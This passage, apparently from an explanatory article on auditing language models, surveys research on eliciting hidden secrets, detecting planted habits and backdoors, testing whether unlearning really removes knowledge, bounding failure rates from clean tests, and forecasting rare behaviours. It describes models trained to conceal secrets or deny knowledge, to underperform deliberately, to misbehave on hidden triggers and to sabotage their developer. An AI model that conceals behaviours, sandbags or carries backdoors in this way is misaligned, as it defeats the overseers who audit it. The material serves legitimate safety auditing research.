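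*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar ranking of methods with simpler secrets. One model was trained to give hints about a secret word without saying it, another to obey coded instructions without revealing them, and a third to tailor its advice to the user's gender while denying any knowledge of it. An auditing model then tried to guess the secret. Prefilling was among the best methods in every case. When the start of its reply was already written for it, as in "My secret is:", a model would often finish the sentence. White-box tools also consistently improved the guesses, but by less.

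One of these tools shows how much sifting internal evidence can need. A sparse autoencoder finds many active features, most of which have nothing to do with the secret, so the researchers scored each feature $f$ by

$$\text{score}(f) = \bar{a}_f \, \ln\frac{1}{d_f}$$

where $\bar{a}_f$ is how strongly the feature is active in the conversation, on average, and $d_f$ is how often it is active in general. A feature with strength 5 that is active half the time scores 5 × 0.69, or about 3.5. One with strength 2 that is active once in 10,000 tokens scores about 18, because its presence is much more surprising. This puts unusual features at the top, but an unusual feature needn't be the secret.

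Sheshadri and colleagues report a different result from an experiment by Taylor and others (2025), in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests. One would most expect black-box access to fail in this case, because a model that hides an ability gives the same answers as a model that lacks it, unless a prompt happens to bring the ability out.

### How the behaviour got there

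Some hidden behaviours may be easy to detect from a model's internal activity only because of how researchers plant them. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied models given extra training on a single subject. They ran each model and its original version on unrelated text and compared their average internal activity over the first few tokens. When they turned the difference into words for a model trained on false facts about baking, they got "Cake", "Culinary" and "masterful". An agent given this information identified the subject of the extra training better than black-box agents did.

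Real training covers many subjects at once, so it may leave no such trace. Szablewski and colleagues tested how much the training method matters. They planted three harmless habits in small open models of about a billion weights: believing eight false facts about baking, preferring Italian food, and mentioning submarines whenever the subject was military. They used seven training methods and adjusted each until the resulting models showed a habit about equally often. Otherwise, a model might have been easier to read simply because its habit was stronger.

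Six of the methods trained a finished model further on example conversations, documents, or pairs of answers with one marked as better, each with and without unrelated material mixed in. The seventh method was more realistic because it worked the habit into the data for one of the model's original training stages, so the model learned it along with everything else at that stage.

Even when two models showed the same habit equally often, it could be easy to detect in one and nearly impossible to detect in the other. The seventh method usually produced some of the hardest cases. Models of a different design that had learned the habit only by imitating a trained model's answers were even harder. Activation oracles revealed the habit 41.1% of the time in the original models and 16.3% of the time in the imitators. The rate was 5.6% for imitators of models that had learned from pairs of answers.

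Mixing in unrelated material had no consistent effect, although Minder and colleagues had found that it reliably hid a habit. In eight comparisons with activation oracles, it made the habit clearly harder to find in two, made it easier in two, and made little difference in four. The ranking of methods also varied with the habit and the underlying model.

Chance made much less difference than the training method. When the researchers repeated the training for the baking habit with the data in three different orders, the results barely changed. Auditors therefore have more reason to worry about the developers' choice of training method than about randomness. But the evidence is limited. The baking habit was hard to read in general, which left little room for differences, and the researchers lacked the resources to repeat the test with the other two habits. All the runs also started from the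 same trained model, so the experiment doesn't show whether a habit would be equally visible in models whose original training had used different seeds.

These experiments also show an advantage of looking inside a model that is harder to see in *AuditBench*. The oracles worked from prompts unrelated to the habit, whereas a black-box investigator that read ordinary answers to such prompts found almost nothing in most of the models. An investigator who sees only the answers has to bring up food to discover the Italian food habit. However, the white-box results were best when the researchers could compare a model with the version it came from. A developer can usually keep that version, but an outside auditor may not have it, and for some behaviours no clean earlier version exists.

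### Looking for the secret in single neurons

Most of the white-box tools so far need training of their own. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), the auditor works with the model's own neurons instead. Researchers still disagree about how many neurons are legible, but what a neuron contributes has a simple form:

$$\text{contribution of neuron } j = a_j(x)\, v_j$$

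Here $a_j(x)$ is how active the neuron is on input $x$, and $v_j$ is a fixed list of numbers. The neuron multiplies $v_j$ by $a_j(x)$ and adds the result to the activity passing through the network. One can interpret a neuron by looking at the passages that activate it most and the words that $v_j$ makes more probable.

Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in a model that had received extra training with the same neuron in the original. They could do this because the extra training starts from the original's weights, whereas neurons with the same number in two models trained from different seeds would be unrelated. Some of the models they studied had *backdoors*, meaning that they misbehave only when a particular trigger appears in the prompt. They found that the extra training reuses functions that neurons already had, and that the neurons helped an auditor find the hidden behaviour. Starting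 the search from the weights is useful here because a tester who doesn't know the trigger could send prompts for years without finding it.

Researchers also examined models that others had trained to forget dangerous knowledge about cyberattacks. The usual test is a quiz, on which a low score suggests that the knowledge is gone. Most of the forgetting methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge behind something like a backdoor instead of removing it. Someone who finds the right prompt could still retrieve hidden knowledge.

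### What 10,000 clean tests leave open

In almost all of these experiments, the model had a hidden behaviour. A developer about to release a model often wants to show that a behaviour is absent, and sampling can show this only up to a limit that can be calculated exactly.

Suppose the developer tests 10,000 prompts, drawn at random from the kind of prompts that users will send, and the model never misbehaves. If it misbehaves at a rate of $p$, the chance of such a clean record is $(1-p)^{10{,}000}$. The highest rate that the record leaves open at 95% confidence is the one at which this chance is 5%:

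$$(1-p)^{10{,}000} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{10{,}000}$$

At that rate, a billion similar uses would produce about 300,000 failures. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but the tests can't show whether it is. A model that fails once in 10,000 prompts has a 37% chance of passing all 10,000 tests, and it would fail about 100,000 times in a billion uses. The developer would need about three billion clean tests to lower the limit to one failure in a billion.

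The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use, because sampling one kind of prompt, however many times, sets no limit on what happens with another kind. For example, the assistant that flatters Anthropic researchers could pass any number of tests in which nobody claims to be one.

### Forecasting from the near misses

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measure how close each test came to failing, which gives more information than recording only that every test passed. A model's answers vary, so every prompt has some probability of producing the behaviour, even if the first answer is harmless. If a prompt produces the behaviour once in 10,000 answers, a single answer will almost certainly not show it. Researchers can still estimate the probability by sampling many answers or by calculating the probability the model assigns to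 one particular harmful answer.

Most of the danger comes from a few prompts with unusually high probabilities, and a larger set of prompts will contain worse ones. To forecast how much worse, the researchers take the ten highest probabilities in the test, convert each one to $-\ln(-\ln p)$, and fit a straight line through these values against the logarithm of their rank. The theory of extreme values gives some reason to expect a straight line here. Extending it leads to a simple rule for $Q(n)$, the highest probability to expect among $n$ prompts:

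$$-\ln Q(n) = C\,n^{-k}$$

The fitted line determines the constants $C$ and $k$. As a simplified example with invented figures, suppose the worst of 100 prompts goes wrong once in a million answers, and the worst of 1,000 goes wrong once in 10,000. Then $-\ln Q$ has fallen by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2, and the rule predicts that it will fall by another third with every further tenfold increase in the number of prompts.

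| Number of prompts | $-\ln Q$ | Probability for the worst prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.8 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 9.2 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 6.1 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 4.1 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 2.7 | 6.5% |

A developer who had tested 1,000 prompts and seen no failure would therefore have reason to expect trouble among a million.

Small risks also add up across prompts. If each of 100,000 prompts has a 1 in 100,000 chance of going wrong, there is a 63% chance that at least one will. Jones and colleagues found real cases in which the total risk was high even though no single prompt was especially dangerous.

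They tested their forecasts on requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 900 prompts to forecast the worst probability among 90,000, and came within a factor of ten of the true figure 86% of the time. Over a wider range of test sizes and models, this fell to 72%, and the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. If those two figures describe the same forecasts, the forecasts outside a factor of ten must have been off by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the prompts did worse, with an average error of 2.4 powers of ten. It also underestimated the danger 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the method based on the top ten, and underestimates are worse than overestimates in a safety test.

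The method also worked for models that were not under attack. The researchers wrote 100,000 system prompts for ordinary jobs, such as medical or sales assistant, and asked the model multiple-choice questions with a bad option, such as seeking more power. Its forecasts of the highest probability that the model would choose that option were off by 0.05 on average. The average error was 0.14 when no tested prompt had made the bad option the more probable one, which is when a developer most needs a forecast.

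Like the bound from clean tests, the forecasts assume that the test prompts come from the same source as the prompts in real use. Attackers break this assumption because they change their approach when it fails. The forecasts also assume that the ten highest probabilities already belong to the extreme part of the distribution that the line describes. If none of the tests contains a hidden trigger, the ten worst prompts are the worst of the harmless kind, and extending their line reveals nothing about what the trigger would do. Because the line is fitted to only ten points, another sample of prompts can also give a rather different line. The researchers could check extrapolations only up to about a thousandfold, whereas going from a few thousand tests to billions of uses requires roughly a millionfold extrapolation.

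A forecast also needs a named behaviour whose probability someone can measure. For example, OpenAI could have forecast its models' mentions of goblins only after someone had thought to count them.

### Planted and unplanned behaviours

The success rates above may be a poor guide to real audits, because planted behaviours may differ from ones that arise by accident. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that their models may be too easy to audit, since training on one behaviour changes a small and readable part of a model's internal activity, while a behaviour that emerges from ordinary training may be more spread out. Szablewski and colleagues' results support this warning, as the habit was often hardest to find after the most realistic training. OpenAI's goblins probably came from one reward among many, and GPT-5.5's recycled training examples resemble the imitation that made Szablewski and colleagues'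 habits so hard to read.

The difference could make black-box methods work better or worse. The goblins were easy to spot from the outside, and nothing had trained the model to deny them, whereas Sheshadri and colleagues worked hard to stop their models from confessing. Concealment probably matters a good deal. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026, *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*) gave an auditor three models trained to sabotage Anthropic but not to hide it, along with two harmless ones. A person working with an automated auditor identified all three saboteurs and did not flag the harmless models. Guessing would sort all five models correctly only about 3% of the time, so this is decent evidence that the audit works on saboteurs that make no effort to hide, but little evidence that it works on those that do.

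Auditors have also found behaviour that nobody planted. An Anthropic agent that holds hundreds of probing conversations at once found seven of ten planted behaviours, as well as a "spiritual bliss" state in a real Claude 4 model. The agent examined only outward behaviour. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues instead used translations of the model's internal activity when they audited Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. They found cases where the model believed it was being tested but its output did not mention this, and they supported this conclusion with independent methods. Such unstated beliefs may become more common if models put less of their reasoning into words, as Lindsey fears. Because a real model comes without a list of its hidden behaviours, nobody can calculate a success rate for these audits or know what they missed.
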